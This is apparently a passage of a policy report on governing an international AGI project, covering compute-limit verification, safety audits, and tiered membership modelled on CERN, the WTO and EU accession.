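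Power meters could provide a simpler check, because a cluster's power use rises and falls regularly during training. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested this on simulated data in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. When the operator did not try to hide the training, five minutes of readings were enough to detect at least 96 per cent of training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Against the most effective concealment they tried, a day of readings was enough to detect at least 87 per cent, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent.

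Even at that low rate, the Compact would get about 36 false alarms a year if it checked 100 innocent sites every day. An alarm should therefore lead to a visit, not a penalty. Kimpson and colleagues also warn that other loads with a similar rhythm can set off their detector, and nobody has yet tried it on the power supply of a real multi-chip facility.

With full access, an inspector in 2026 could establish fairly confidently how many chips a declared site holds, but could be less sure that the site was not carrying out a large training run. Methods that need less access are further from being usable. Ansari places on-chip counters, which would record how much computation each chip had done, at the research stage, and cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for wide deployment. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues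 (2025) describe six largely independent layers of verification. They expect states to be able to get round the three that rely on chips and sensors until there has been much more research. The other three are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. Governments could begin using these with little preparation, but nobody knows how well these methods would work against a state whose staff were loyal.

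Undeclared sites are a bigger weakness. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, which is about 10,000 H100-class chips. In the one open study they rely on, an image classifier recognised every site above that size and missed every smaller one in its sample. They also acknowledge that a determined state might hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

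Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further tracing would leave about a million unaccounted for. If each matched an H100, a million chips in one place could reach the limit in about a month. It is very unlikely that one government has them all, but the possibility is a reason to start a registry as early as possible. Once the registry covers every new chip, inspectors will need to search for hidden chips only when a state joins.

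### How long the margin lasts

The eight-year estimate for a hidden site assumes H100-class chips and today's training methods. Suppose new chips do three times as much work for the same electricity, and better algorithms need only an eighth of the computation to reach a given level of ability. Both figures are invented, but progress of this size within a few years would not be surprising.

| Hidden site drawing 10 megawatts | Time to match today's 10²⁷ FLOP run |
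|---|---|
| H100-class chips, today's algorithms | 7.9 years |
| Better chips | 2.6 years |
| Better algorithms | 1 year |
| Both | 4 months |

The Compact can deal with better chips by counting computing capacity instead of chips. Better algorithms are harder to deal with because they weaken the limit itself, as a leaked training method would. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers having inspectors review the code for large training runs to look for new methods. This works only for code run on chips inspectors already monitor, and it would show them some of a state's most valuable secrets.

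Distributed training lets separate data centres work on one model, so the size of a site becomes a less reliable guide to the danger it poses. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. Those models are small by frontier standards, but Scher and Thiergart already think inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centres. The Compact's entry conditions should therefore cover a country's total capacity as well as its largest site.

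Developers also use a lot of computation after the first stage of training. They have models practise on difficult problems, and they let finished models reason for longer before answering. The limit can cover the practice if the charter adds it to the model's total. Of the four proposals with limits, only the one by Scher and colleagues sets a separate figure for later training, 10²³ FLOP. Longer reasoning is part of ordinary use and falls outside any training limit, so the core can restrict it only by limiting how many chips a state has, which is another reason to cap associates' purchases.

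Forethought's draft would allow repeated cuts to the limit in response, but a lower limit would bring in smaller sites, and at some point they would be too small to find. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail before the other checks do.

Members also need some protection from changes to the limit. If a country joined when the limit was 10²⁷ FLOP and the core cut it to 10²⁵ the following spring, a university halfway through a legal project could find itself breaking the treaty. The charter should specify who revises the limit, by what method and with how much notice. Finke recommends four months' notice for leaving an agreement, because that is about how long the fastest frontier data centre took to build. Four months would be a reasonable minimum for changing the limit too.

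### Checking safety commitments

Safety can't be measured in a unit the way compute is measured in FLOPs, so an inspector's confidence depends mostly on how much access they have. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four AI Assurance Levels for audits of AI companies.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors can establish | What they could miss | When feasible, as of January 2026 |
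|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months; remote use of the model, some documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment | Already |
| 2 | Months; logs, staff interviews, some access to the model's internals | Whether the company's own tests were genuine and it followed its release rules | Secret training runs, sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
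| 3 | Years; full access | Most concealment, including large undisclosed runs | Compromised monitoring equipment or chips | Perhaps early 2027, with investment |
| 4 | Continuous; surprise inspections by several independent teams | Deliberate deception, even by a very capable party | Entirely new methods of evasion | Perhaps late 2027, with investment |

Rival governments would want the fourth level, which Brundage and colleagues describe as "treaty-grade". The main obstacles are missing technology and a shortage of auditors who know how to use it, rather than money. Brundage and colleagues guess that the top two levels would cost several million dollars a year, whereas 290,000 H100s would cost about $9 billion at the 2025 price Scher and colleagues give.

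Evaluations are the commitment that outsiders can check best today. Auditors can run their own tests for dangerous abilities, and with second-level access they can repeat the developer's tests and compare the results. They also need to know that the model they tested is the one in use. Scher and Thiergart suggest running both the test and the model in use in a protected area of the chip, which would confirm that the weights are the same without revealing them. They doubt that existing chips are secure enough for this to work against a government. Even a genuine test may be poor, because researchers are still learning how to measure many of the properties that matter.

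Anyone can confirm that a company has published a safety framework, but an inspector learns very little from this. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that leading companies' frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear authority to make decisions. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), a July report on the same index, said that the largest companies had weakened key commitments. If the entry condition is only that a framework be published, a state could meet it in March and have a much weaker framework by August. The Compact should require the framework to state what test result would stop a release and who has the power to stop it. Auditors should then check whether the company followed these rules in its most recent release.

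Incident reports are hard to judge, because a country that reports no incidents may be very safe or may be hiding them. An inspector can check whether an office receives reports and passes them on, then compare its records with incidents that became public in other ways. Fewer than 30 per cent of the countries in the World Internet Conference's assessment had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. Most candidates would need time and help to set up such arrangements, and refusing them entry until then would only delay the reports.

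Belfield refers to five levels of security for model weights, defined by RAND, an American research organisation. A developer at the third level can probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, but only the highest levels are meant to stop a capable state. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company had reached the third level. Inspectors can hire people to attack a site, which may prove that it is insecure but cannot prove that it is secure, because other attackers, or the same ones with more time, might get in.

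All these findings go out of date. Brundage and colleagues recommend that a certificate state its assumptions and lapse when they no longer hold, for example after a company changes the model or its safeguards. The Compact could apply the same rule to states, so that a data centre's certificate would lapse if the owner doubled the centre's size.

### A model set of conditions

The table below lists conditions for the Compact's non-members in good standing (outer), associates (middle) and core states (inner). Each tier must also meet the conditions of the tiers outside it, except that core states may train above the limit within the project.

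| Tier | Condition | Evidence | Who judges | If the state fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer | No training above 10²⁷ FLOP outside the project, counting all stages of training | Declared sites above 1,000 H100-equivalents, chip registry, visits to sites above 10,000 | Inspectorate | Blocked visit: 30 days to admit inspectors, then benefits stop. Proven breach: benefits stop at once |
| Outer | Reports serious AI incidents within a week | A named office, its records, comparison with publicly known incidents | Inspectorate | Technical help first, then part of its income withheld |
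| Middle | Uses the project's chips only as declared | Power and traffic records, reruns of sample jobs | Inspectorate | No new chips until it explains the discrepancy |
| Middle | Enforces AI safety and export-control laws | Decisions in real cases, including at least one against a domestic company | Regulators from three states outside the core | Keeps outer-tier rights and may reapply after a year |
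| Inner | Guards weights against other states | Repeated trial attacks, checks on staff and suppliers | Two separate audit teams | Its sites lose the weights until they pass |
| Inner | Tests each model before use and can stop its release | Full access for auditors, records of past decisions | The same teams, with associates' engineers | The model stays out of use |

The numbers are only a starting point for negotiation. The outer tier has no political condition and does not require an advanced regulator, so a poor country with no large data centres could qualify within months. It would need a short register, an incident office and an occasional visit to confirm that the register was complete.

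A blocked visit has its own penalty because inspectors will often be unable to prove a violation. Without that penalty, a state that had broken the limit would do better to refuse inspectors than to let them in. Financial auditors already draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason, and Brundage and colleagues recommend the same for AI.

The inspectorate's independence depends partly on who pays it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors at the third level to be paid by someone other than the organisation they audit. The core pays most of the Compact's costs, so it could punish an unwelcome finding by cutting the inspectorate's budget. Setting the budget for five years at a time would make this harder. Inspectors should also have a deadline, perhaps six months. If they miss it, a candidate for the outer or middle tier that has supplied all the evidence should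 get in automatically. Otherwise, the core could keep a country waiting indefinitely without refusing it.

Admission to the inner tier will probably always involve a political judgement, since its members hold the weights and decide what to build next. If so, the charter should say that core states vote on new core members. A vague technical test would also let them reject any applicant, but it would present a political decision as a technical one.

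### Whether the founders take their own tests

Outsiders could fairly object that the founders write these tests and never have to take them. Part of the exemption is unavoidable, because the core exists to carry out the training runs that everyone else gives up, but it need not cover safety and security. Forethought's draft would have the project follow a "responsible scaling policy" (rules that tie further development to safeguards), approved by members with two-thirds of the votes. The founders would have just enough votes to approve it alone, so they could set their own safety standard.

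Scher and colleagues' proposal would subject the leading states to inspection too. The United States and China would both accept limits on their own chips, and each could gather its own evidence about the other. They would insist on this because they are rivals. The Compact's founders are five close allies with much less reason to inspect one another, so they are more likely to exempt themselves.

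*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) suggests internal remedies, including a specialised audit that goes beyond normal government oversight and a team that estimates the risk of catastrophe and is separate from the people managing that risk. These would help the project catch its own mistakes, but a country in the outer tier would still have to take the results on trust.

The founders' best argument for an exemption is that every inspector is another person who might leak the project's secrets. That risk is a better reason to restrict what inspectors can take away than to keep them out. Auditors in other industries examine confidential material on the owner's premises, under strict agreements about what they may disclose. The Compact's inspectors could do the same and send the outer tiers only their conclusions.

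It is harder to decide what should happen if the core fails. Releasing the other states from their limits would punish the core by starting the race that everyone wanted to avoid. A better penalty would bar the core from using its next model until it had fixed the problem. Associates whose consent is needed to decrypt new models could withhold it until the auditors were satisfied.

The founders should also take the tests before they invite anyone else. They might well fail the security test, since no company had reached even RAND's third level in 2024, and it would be better to learn this before demanding the same of others. The trial would also show whether the inspections work. If inspectors cannot account for the chips in a data centre whose owner is trying to help them, they have little chance of doing so in China.

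## Giving observers and associates a defined place

The Compact's twelve associates and twenty observers would have a place in the project without deciding what it builds. Organisations create such places for three reasons. A candidate may need time to learn the rules while the members judge whether it is ready. Some states want to work with an organisation for decades without a member's costs, and the members may want their money and skills. Or the members may give a state a title as a polite way of refusing it membership.

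The title alone rarely shows which reason applies. NATO's Partnership for Peace included both Poland, which joined NATO five years after entering the partnership, and Switzerland, which has never applied. In September 2026 the president of the European Commission proposed an alliance that could make Canada the EU's first "associate member", according to Euronews' *What does it mean to be an 'associate member' of the EU?* (2026). Only European states can join the EU, so Canada would presumably remain an associate. A Balkan country offered the same title might well see it as a refusal of full membership.

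The rules attached to observer or associate status are good evidence of its purpose. A step towards membership should come with conditions, a deadline and someone who has to make a decision. A lasting partnership doesn't need a deadline, but it needs benefits that make it worth keeping. A status with no route to membership and few benefits is probably a refusal.

### How CERN opened its membership

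In June 2010, the member states of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, voted unanimously in its Council to open membership to countries anywhere in the world. CERN's founding convention had never restricted membership to Europe. *Broader horizons ahead*, in the CERN Bulletin, explains that more than 10,000 people from around the world were using the laboratory and that wider membership would help it find new resources.

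The Council considers an application only after expressing an interest in doing so. European states are to remain the majority, and an applicant must spend at least two years as an associate.

CERN has two kinds of associate membership, a "pre-stage to Membership" that normally lasts two to five years and a regular form with no time limit. Both kinds of associate can attend the Council, except its closed sessions, but cannot vote. According to slides from CERN, a regular associate pays at least 10 per cent of what it would owe as a member, and a state in the pre-stage pays at least 25 per cent. A country whose full share would be 20 million Swiss francs a year would therefore pay at least 2 million as a regular associate or 5 million in the pre-stage. The higher minimum gives a candidate's finance ministry some practice at paying for membership and shows the members whether the candidate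 is serious.

Associate members of CERN get practical benefits as well as a seat. When Chile became an associate member in April 2026, its citizens could apply for fixed-term jobs at the laboratory and Chilean companies could bid for contracts, according to CERN (2026).

### Who moved up and who stayed

CERN's *Our Member States* lists 25 members and 11 associates as of autumn 2026. Five states have entered the pre-stage to membership since 2010, and four of them (Israel, Serbia, Estonia and Slovenia) are now members.

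Israel was the quickest. *File:CERN members.png*, a wiki page and so a weak source, lists it as an observer in about 2005. It had applied for membership by the 2010 decision. *News from CERN LHC Status and Strategy for Linear Colliders* (Heuer, 2012) reported that negotiations on its pre-stage status were complete, and Israel became a member in January 2014. Slovenia had also applied by June 2010 but entered the pre-stage only in 2017 and became a member in 2025. Its pre-stage lasted almost twice as long as ChatGPT has existed, so an AGI project could not copy this timetable.

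At CERN, a candidate that falls short of full membership can become a regular associate instead. CERN's *Council Resolution on the Admission of the Republic of Cyprus* (2025) records that Cyprus applied in 2009 and entered the pre-stage in 2016. The Council postponed the deadline for a review visit by a year at Cyprus's request. In 2023 the reviewers found that Cyprus had kept its obligations and met most of the criteria, but that its physics community needed to grow and get more funding. Later that year the Council decided that a state in the pre-stage could become a regular associate if it agreed and there were good reasons, and Cyprus asked to do so in 2024. The Cyprus News Agency reported that the Cypriot parliament unanimously approved the change in July 2026.

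This was partly a polite refusal, but a fairly good one. Cyprus learned what it lacked, kept a useful status, and avoided paying a full member's share for a community that had 12 registered CERN users at the end of 2024. However, the time limit did not force anyone to decide, and the Council acted on Cyprus's status in a closed session, which associates cannot attend.

India and Pakistan are regular associates and are not on the path to membership, as Research Professional News noted when Slovenia entered the pre-stage. The status looks like a real partnership for them, since both have scientists at the laboratory and their companies can compete for its contracts. Turkey is harder to classify because it applied for full membership before the 2010 decision and then became a regular associate, which may have been a compromise or a disappointment.

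Regular associates can still seek full membership. Lithuania has been an associate member of CERN since 2018 and now wants to become a full member. Its science ministry says the country's scientific and technological capacity has grown considerably (Lrytas, *Lietuvoje lankosi CERN tarybos pirmininkas*, 2026), and the president of CERN's Council visited Vilnius in October to discuss the country's readiness.

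The United States is the most active non-member at CERN but has only observer status, the lowest formal status. American institutes accounted for 2,101 CERN users at the end of 2024, according to CERN (2025), compared with 1,657 from Italy, the largest group from any member state. Observers may attend the Council's open sessions, while separate agreements let their scientists take part in experiments. CERN announced in 2010 that it would phase out observer status for states, yet the United States and Japan still have it. Presumably neither side has seen much reason to change an arrangement that gives American scientists access to the experiments and gives CERN their contributions.

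### How CERN ended cooperation with Russia

Russia was also an observer until CERN suspended its status on 8 March 2022, two weeks after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The scientific work continued until 30 November 2024, when the Council let Russia's cooperation agreement expire. Such agreements normally run for five years and renew automatically unless one side gives six months' notice, according to CERN (2023). When the Council first announced this plan in 2022, CERN's director-general described it as "leaving the door ajar" for later cooperation, as reported in Research Professional News' *Cooperation agreements will not be renewed after 2024 expiry*.

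About 1,000 scientists from institutes in Russia had worked at CERN before the war, according to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024). The delay gave colleagues time to take over their tasks, and about 90 of the scientists found posts in Europe or the United States. CERN and its partners still had to replace equipment worth 50 million Swiss francs and 2.3 million francs a year towards running costs.

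The break was also incomplete, because CERN kept a limited agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research near Moscow, an international body that gets nearly 80 per cent of its budget from Russia. Supporters called the agreement a channel for future cooperation. Critics pointed out that the institute works with at least 78 Russian organisations under sanctions for trying to acquire items for the military.

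As a full member that supplies components, Russia has fared better at ITER, the international fusion reactor under construction in France. It still has a role in the project despite EU sanctions, according to Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026). An observer is probably much easier to remove than a member whose parts the project needs.

### A deadline at the WTO and none at the Arctic Council

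At the WTO, observer status is meant to lead to membership. According to the WTO's membership list, observer governments must start accession negotiations within five years, and only the Holy See is exempt. Turkmenistan became an observer in July 2020 on this understanding. It applied 16 months later, according to Progres.online's *Turkmenistan’s WTO Accession Timeline*, and in February 2022 members set up a working party to negotiate with it.

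The deadline covers only the start of the process. Equatorial Guinea applied in 2007 but did not submit its first memorandum on its trade rules until December 2022, according to the WTO's *Annual Report 2023* (2023). Governments can also ask for more time, as Ethiopia did. The rule therefore makes the purpose of the status clear but does little to hurry a government that has lost interest.

The WTO's procurement agreement labels its observers more clearly. According to *Agreement on Government Procurement* in Deardorffs' Glossary of International Economics, in January 2016 it listed ten observers negotiating accession, including China, separately from others such as India and Brazil.

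The eight members of the Arctic Council, a forum for cooperation in the far north, all have territory in the Arctic. China became an observer in 2013 but cannot become a member, regardless of its conduct, because it has no Arctic territory. To be admitted as an observer, it had to recognise the Arctic states' sovereignty in the region. It can join working groups and propose projects through a member, and the members review its status periodically. China has called itself a "near-Arctic state" since 2018, but this gives it no extra rights in the Council.

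| Status | Time limit | Route to membership | Apparent purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERN associate in the pre-stage | Normally two to five years | Yes, after a review | Learning before joining |
| CERN regular associate | None | Only through the pre-stage | Lasting partnership |
| WTO observer | Five years to start negotiations | Yes, on terms the members accept | Learning before joining |
| Arctic Council observer | None, but periodic reviews | None for a state outside the Arctic | Lasting partnership on the members' terms |

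China accepted observer status in the Arctic Council partly because the Council mainly sponsors research and issues recommendations, so little was at stake. A permanent observer of an AGI project would have much more reason to resent the arrangement, because it would be watching other governments build something that could decide its future.

### Terms for an AGI project's observers

The Compact should copy CERN and separate candidates from partners, so that governments can see what they have been offered. A candidate observer would be working towards associate status and have a deadline. A partner observer would have no deadline and could ask to become a candidate at any time.

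Two years would be a reasonable limit on candidacy. By then the inspectorate would have to report whether the state met the conditions for associate status, and the core would have to promote it or explain in writing what was missing. A state that fell short could become a partner, as Cyprus did, and try again later. Without that option, its government might have to choose between humiliation at home and leaving the project.

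Both kinds of observer should be able to attend safety reviews. They would already receive summaries of the test results before the core put a model to use. In an open session they could question the people who ran the tests and put an objection on record, and the core could discuss the details of dangerous abilities in a closed session afterwards. The core could move everything important into the closed session, so the charter should list the permitted reasons for closing one and require the core to tell observers what it decided there. Associates' engineers have seen the full results, so they should attend both sessions.

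The council could suspend an observer's seat within days for an illegal training run or an attempt to steal secrets, much as CERN suspended Russia's observer status. Losing the seat should not by itself end the state's access to the project's models, and that access would have its own rules on notice. An observer also shouldn't lose its seat for criticising the core, since criticism is a large part of its role.

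### Whether observers would notice a secret project

One argument for observers is that they would notice if the core developed AI in secret, which would deter it from trying. This argument has some merit. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. An observer who attends every meeting could similarly notice that senior engineers had stopped appearing or that reports had become vague.

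Observers are unlikely to discover a hidden training run by attending council meetings. In the 1980s, international inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites without discovering its secret weapons programme, and they had far more access than a diplomat in a meeting room would. Having many observers may not help much either. If each of twenty observers had an independent 5 per cent chance of noticing a hidden run, there would be a 64 per cent chance that at least one would notice, but that figure could stay close to 5 per cent if they all relied on the same report from the core members.

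Observers would do better with figures they could check. Suppose the core had two million H100-class chips and its records accounted for the work of only 1.6 million. A training run on the other 400,000 could reach 10²⁷ FLOP in about ten weeks. Quarterly accounts could arrive after such a run had finished, so observers should get monthly accounts certified by the inspectorate. They could also receive confidential reports from the project's staff, who are more likely than any visitor to know about a secret run.

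An observer's ability to detect a hidden training run would not necessarily deter the core from attempting one. Flyorov's discovery did not stop the American bomb, and it helped start a Soviet one. An observer that found a hidden run could make it public or abandon its own limits, which might start a race. Deterrence would be stronger if associates then refused consent to decrypt the model, because the core could not use what it had built in secret.

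### Whether observers would spy

The argument against observer status is that it would give rival states a channel for espionage. Some would certainly try to use it. Their delegates would meet engineers, learn who worked on what, and perhaps find someone with debts or a grievance whom they could recruit.

A council seat is much less useful to a spy than a job in the laboratory. Klaus Fuchs, who gave the Soviet Union details of the first atomic bombs, worked at Los Alamos as part of the mission from Britain, a full partner in the project. The Soviet Union had no observers there. The Compact would lower the risk far more by watching the core's own staff than by excluding twenty diplomats. It should still keep those diplomats out of its laboratories and require them to report their contacts with engineers.

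The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because the information that would expose a hidden run is mostly different from the information needed to build a rival system. Observers can check chip numbers, power use and the size and dates of training runs without learning any training methods. Belfield thought a joint project could share some of these facts even with adversaries. Sharing them carries some risk, since a rival that learned of an enormous planned run might hurry to start its own. But the rival would probably hear about a data centre big enough for that run anyway, and without the core's figures it might assume something worse.

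## Admitting members in stages, as the European Union does

A candidate observer of the Compact might have to spend years reforming its laws, relying on a promise of admission. The European Union has made such promises for decades. It grew from six members to 28 before Britain left, and the latest country to join was Croatia, in 2013.

### From application to membership

Any European state that respects the EU's values may apply to join. The European Commission, the EU's executive, first gives an opinion, and national leaders then decide whether to make the country a candidate, according to the European Parliament's *The Enlargement of the Union*. A further decision opens negotiations. These are mostly about timing and temporary exceptions, because a candidate has to adopt almost all existing EU law.

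The EU divides its law into chapters, 33 of which cover particular subjects such as taxation or fisheries. In a stage called screening, the Commission assesses how prepared the candidate is in each. The members may then set opening benchmarks, which the candidate must meet before talks on a subject begin. It must meet closing benchmarks before those talks can end, as the European Commission's *EU accession negotiations* (2025) explains. The members close each chapter only provisionally and can return to it until they have agreed on everything. The result is a treaty, which needs the European Parliament's consent and ratification by the candidate and every member state.

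All 27 member governments have to agree at each step, so any one of them can block it. Under the current rules they take 42 decisions: one on candidate status, one on opening talks, six on opening groups of chapters, 33 on closing chapters and one on the treaty. They often take several at one meeting.

The European Council (1993) set the basic conditions for membership at a summit in Copenhagen, where it agreed that the associated countries of Central and Eastern Europe "that so desire shall become members". A candidate needs stable institutions that guarantee democracy, the rule of law, human rights and the protection of minorities. It also needs a market economy that can withstand competition inside the EU, and the ability to take on a member's obligations. The leaders added that the EU's own "capacity to absorb new members" was an important consideration. A candidate can do very little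 about that capacity, and the leaders set no test for it, so they can cite it to refuse a country that has met every other condition.

### The reform of 2020

The European Commission's *Enhancing the accession process* (2020) grouped the 33 chapters into six clusters, and the members open each cluster with a single decision. The "fundamentals" cluster, which includes the courts, basic rights and public procurement, opens first and closes last. No other chapter can close until the candidate has met interim benchmarks on the rule of law, so a government can't finish the easy subjects and leave reform of its corrupt courts until the end.

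The reform also put more emphasis on reversing candidates' progress. Members could suspend talks, reopen closed chapters, cut funding or withdraw benefits such as access to EU markets. Agence Europe's *Commission presents its new methodology for a more political and reversible process* reports that France and the Netherlands were among those that had asked for this, and notes that the EU could already halt an accession. In serious cases the Commission wanted to use "reverse qualified majority voting", under which its proposal takes effect unless a large majority of governments votes against it. It suggested this rule only for penalties, so a single government could still stop a candidate from advancing.

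In return, candidates that made enough progress would get more money and early entry to some EU programmes and markets. They might also attend important EU meetings as observers.

### Why candidates comply

Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier (2017), in *The Europeanization of Eastern Europe*, treat accession as a bargain. In their "external incentives model", a government will meet the EU's conditions if it expects to gain more from the reward than it loses by complying. A large reward that comes soon works better than a small or distant one. Clear conditions also help, because a government that doesn't know what the EU wants may delay or do the wrong thing. The obstacles to complying are mostly domestic. Ministers may go to prison if the courts become honest, and a powerful ministry or industry may be able to block a reform.

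The government also has to believe that it will get in if it complies and stay out if it doesn't. Suppose it values membership at 100 and avoiding the reforms at 40. It thinks it has a 90 per cent chance of admission with the reforms and a 10 per cent chance without them. The expected gain from reforming is then 80, well above the 40 it gives up. If it comes to expect a veto even if it reforms, and the 90 per cent falls to 30, the gain is only 20 and it should stop reforming. It should also stop if it thinks the EU needs it so badly that it has a 60 per cent chance without reforms, because the gain is then only 30.

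A strong negotiating position makes a promise of membership harder to believe. The EU loses little by keeping a small, poor country out, so its threat to do so is credible, but the country may reasonably suspect that it will be kept out even if it meets the conditions. The Compact's core would have the same problem with most of the states on its list.

Ten countries, eight of them formerly communist, joined the EU in 2004, and Bulgaria and Romania followed in 2007. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier report that the formerly communist countries adopted EU rules selectively before the EU offered them membership, and that its conditions became their main reason for adopting the rules afterwards. They found that whether countries met conditions of any kind depended partly on how credible the conditions were. For democratic reforms, it also depended on how much the changes threatened the government's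 hold on power, and for ordinary regulations, on how clear the rules were.

This evidence is good but not independent, since the 2017 paper reviews existing studies, including some by the same two scholars. The published version, *The Europeanization of Eastern Europe* (2019), adds that the model assumes generally favourable background conditions without fully specifying them. Most of these countries wanted to become western democracies anyway, so the model may not work for a government with other goals.

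Smaller rewards can also work if they come soon. Croatia cooperated with the international tribunal when the EU made the start of accession talks depend on the arrest of General Ante Gotovina, a war crimes suspect. Serbia entered a dialogue with Kosovo in 2011 after the EU made clear that Serbia's bid for membership would otherwise go no further, and the Commission promptly recommended making Serbia a candidate.

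### Turkey and North Macedonia

Turkey applied to join the EU in 1987 and became a candidate in 1999. It made major reforms in the early 2000s, when membership looked possible, and these earned it the start of negotiations in 2005. But between 55 and 59 per cent of EU citizens opposed its entry in surveys from 2005 to 2010, and most did so whether or not it met the conditions. France and Austria announced that they would hold referendums on it. The EU also refused to close any more negotiating chapters until Turkey extended its customs union to Cyprus. Turkey has opened 16 chapters and closed one, and the talks have in practice been frozen since its government's crackdown after the failed 2016 coup.

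Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier consider this the clearest case of lost credibility leading to lost influence. They may overstate the EU's role. By their own account, the governing party had a strong interest in the early reforms because the reforms weakened the old secular establishment. Once the party controlled the state, it had much less reason to limit state power, and a more credible promise of membership might not have changed that.

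North Macedonia is a better test because it made the concession that a member demanded. It became a candidate in 2005 and adopted EU law quickly, but from 2009 Greece blocked talks over the name "Macedonia", which is also the name of a Greek region. Reform slowed from 2010, and the government tightened its control of the state. In 2019 the country changed its name. That October, France blocked talks with North Macedonia and Albania, although the Commission had found both ready, as Emerging Europe's *EU formally reveals enlargement proposals* recounts. The members agreed to talks in March 2020, but a dispute with Bulgaria over history, language and identity helped delay the opening until July 2022. By November 2025, North Macedonia had completed its screening but had not opened any negotiating chapters.

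None of these vetoes concerned a benchmark that the Commission had found unmet. A country can meet every published condition and still face an additional demand from one member. Other candidates can see this, so each such veto probably weakens the promise to them as well.

### Hungary after it joined

New members of the EU mostly kept complying with ordinary EU law after they joined, although the external incentives model predicts that they will comply less once the EU no longer has membership to offer them. Between 2008 and 2015 the Commission sent most new members fewer formal warnings than most old ones, with Poland the main exception. Part of the reason may be that the Commission can take governments to court, and the court can fine them. Countries that had built specialised offices to apply EU law before joining also complied better afterwards.

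The EU struggled to protect democracy in Hungary, whose government began concentrating power in 2010, six years after the country joined. The EU can suspend a member's voting rights for a serious and persistent breach of its values, but all the other members must first agree that the breach exists, so a single friendly government can block the suspension. The EU had more success where Hungary had also broken an ordinary EU law. After Hungary forced judges to retire early, it eventually complied with EU rules on the retirement age, but it compensated the judges instead of giving them their jobs back.

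Hungary also kept its veto over other countries' applications. The EU formally opened negotiations with Ukraine and Moldova in June 2024. By November 2025 Ukraine had met the conditions for opening three negotiating clusters, according to the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS, *2025 Enlargement Package shows progress towards EU membership for key enlargement partners*, 2025), but the members had opened none. They opened the first on 15 June 2026, after Hungarians elected a new government (Jozwiak, *With EU Door Finally Open*). Moldova had to wait too, although Hungary's quarrel was with Ukraine.

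The new Hungarian government had its own reservations but dropped them in October, according to The New Union Post's *Ukraine and Moldova are ready to open Clusters 2 and 3* (2026). Around the same time, Ukraine passed a law on education for minorities. A Ukrainian news summary, h.ua's *ЄС відкрив для України 2-й і 3-й переговорні кластери* (2026), links the law to Hungary's conditions.

### The four leading candidates in December 2026

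| Candidate | Talks formally opened | Latest position | Target for finishing talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montenegro | June 2012 | 25 of 33 chapters provisionally closed | 2026 |
| Albania | July 2022 | Has begun closing chapters | 2027 |
| Moldova | June 2024 | 24 of 33 chapters open | 2028 |
| Ukraine | June 2024 | 24 of 33 chapters open | 2028 |

The candidates set the targets themselves, according to European Newsroom's *Europe's next chapter*. The count for Ukraine and Moldova comes from The New Union Post's *Ukraine and Moldova are 9 steps away from the EU final stage* (2026). Both countries hope to open the rest soon, and The New Union Post's *The month of truth for historic 2026 of EU accession is here* (2026) treats December as decisive for all four candidates.

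Montenegro closed seven chapters in its first 13 years of talks and another 18 in the following year. The Brussels Times' *Montenegro nears EU accession goal as two more negotiation chapters closed* (2026) reports that Ireland's Europe minister said Montenegro's goal of closing the rest by the end of December was realistic. Under the model, Montenegro sped up because the reward was near. But Russia's invasion of Ukraine has also given the existing members a strategic reason to enlarge, so they may instead have become easier to satisfy.

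Meanwhile, the Commission wants to give candidates more access before they join. In October it proposed phasing them into selected policy areas, including energy, transport, AI and defence, according to *Montenegro*, a consultancy's briefing (Istrate, 2026). These proposals are not legally binding. In November it proposed a more predictable way for candidates to enter EU programmes and agencies (The New Union Post's *The EU's idea behind the new model of gradual integration*, 2026).

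Gradual integration gives candidates some benefits sooner, and the EU can withdraw them if a candidate backslides. However, a candidate that already has most of the benefits has less reason to finish the painful reforms. The members also have less reason to admit it, since they already have its cooperation without giving it a vote.

The October package would also add safeguards to future accession treaties. In the most serious cases, the EU could suspend a new member's vote in the Council, where national ministers adopt laws, according to The Brussels Times' *EU sets framework for expansion, hints at tougher safeguards for new members* (2026). This would address the problem Hungary exposed, but only for countries that have not joined yet, such as Montenegro, and not for Hungary itself. Montenegrins could fairly call membership on these terms partial.

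### A ladder for the Compact

The Compact could turn its tiers into a ladder on which each step brings a new benefit and gives the members a deadline.

| Step | New benefit | Test | Members must answer within | Way back down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Signatory | Use of the project's models through an API at a fixed price | Declares its data centres and halts any frontier training run | One month | Access stops if it withdraws the declaration |
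| 2. Non-member in good standing | A share of income and a guaranteed supply | Inspectors confirm the declaration, and an incident office is working | Six months | Benefits stop after a proven breach or 30 days of blocked inspections |
| 3. Candidate observer | A council seat, safety summaries, help with building a regulator | One year of clean inspections | Three months | Loses the seat but keeps step 2 |
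| 4. Associate | Chips, places on the testing teams, a vote on prices | Enforces its AI safety and export-control laws in real cases | Two years from becoming a candidate | No new chips, then a return to step 3 |
| 5. Core member | The weights and a vote on everything | Guards weights against other states and can stop an unsafe release | One year, with written reasons | Loses its votes and has to give up the weights |

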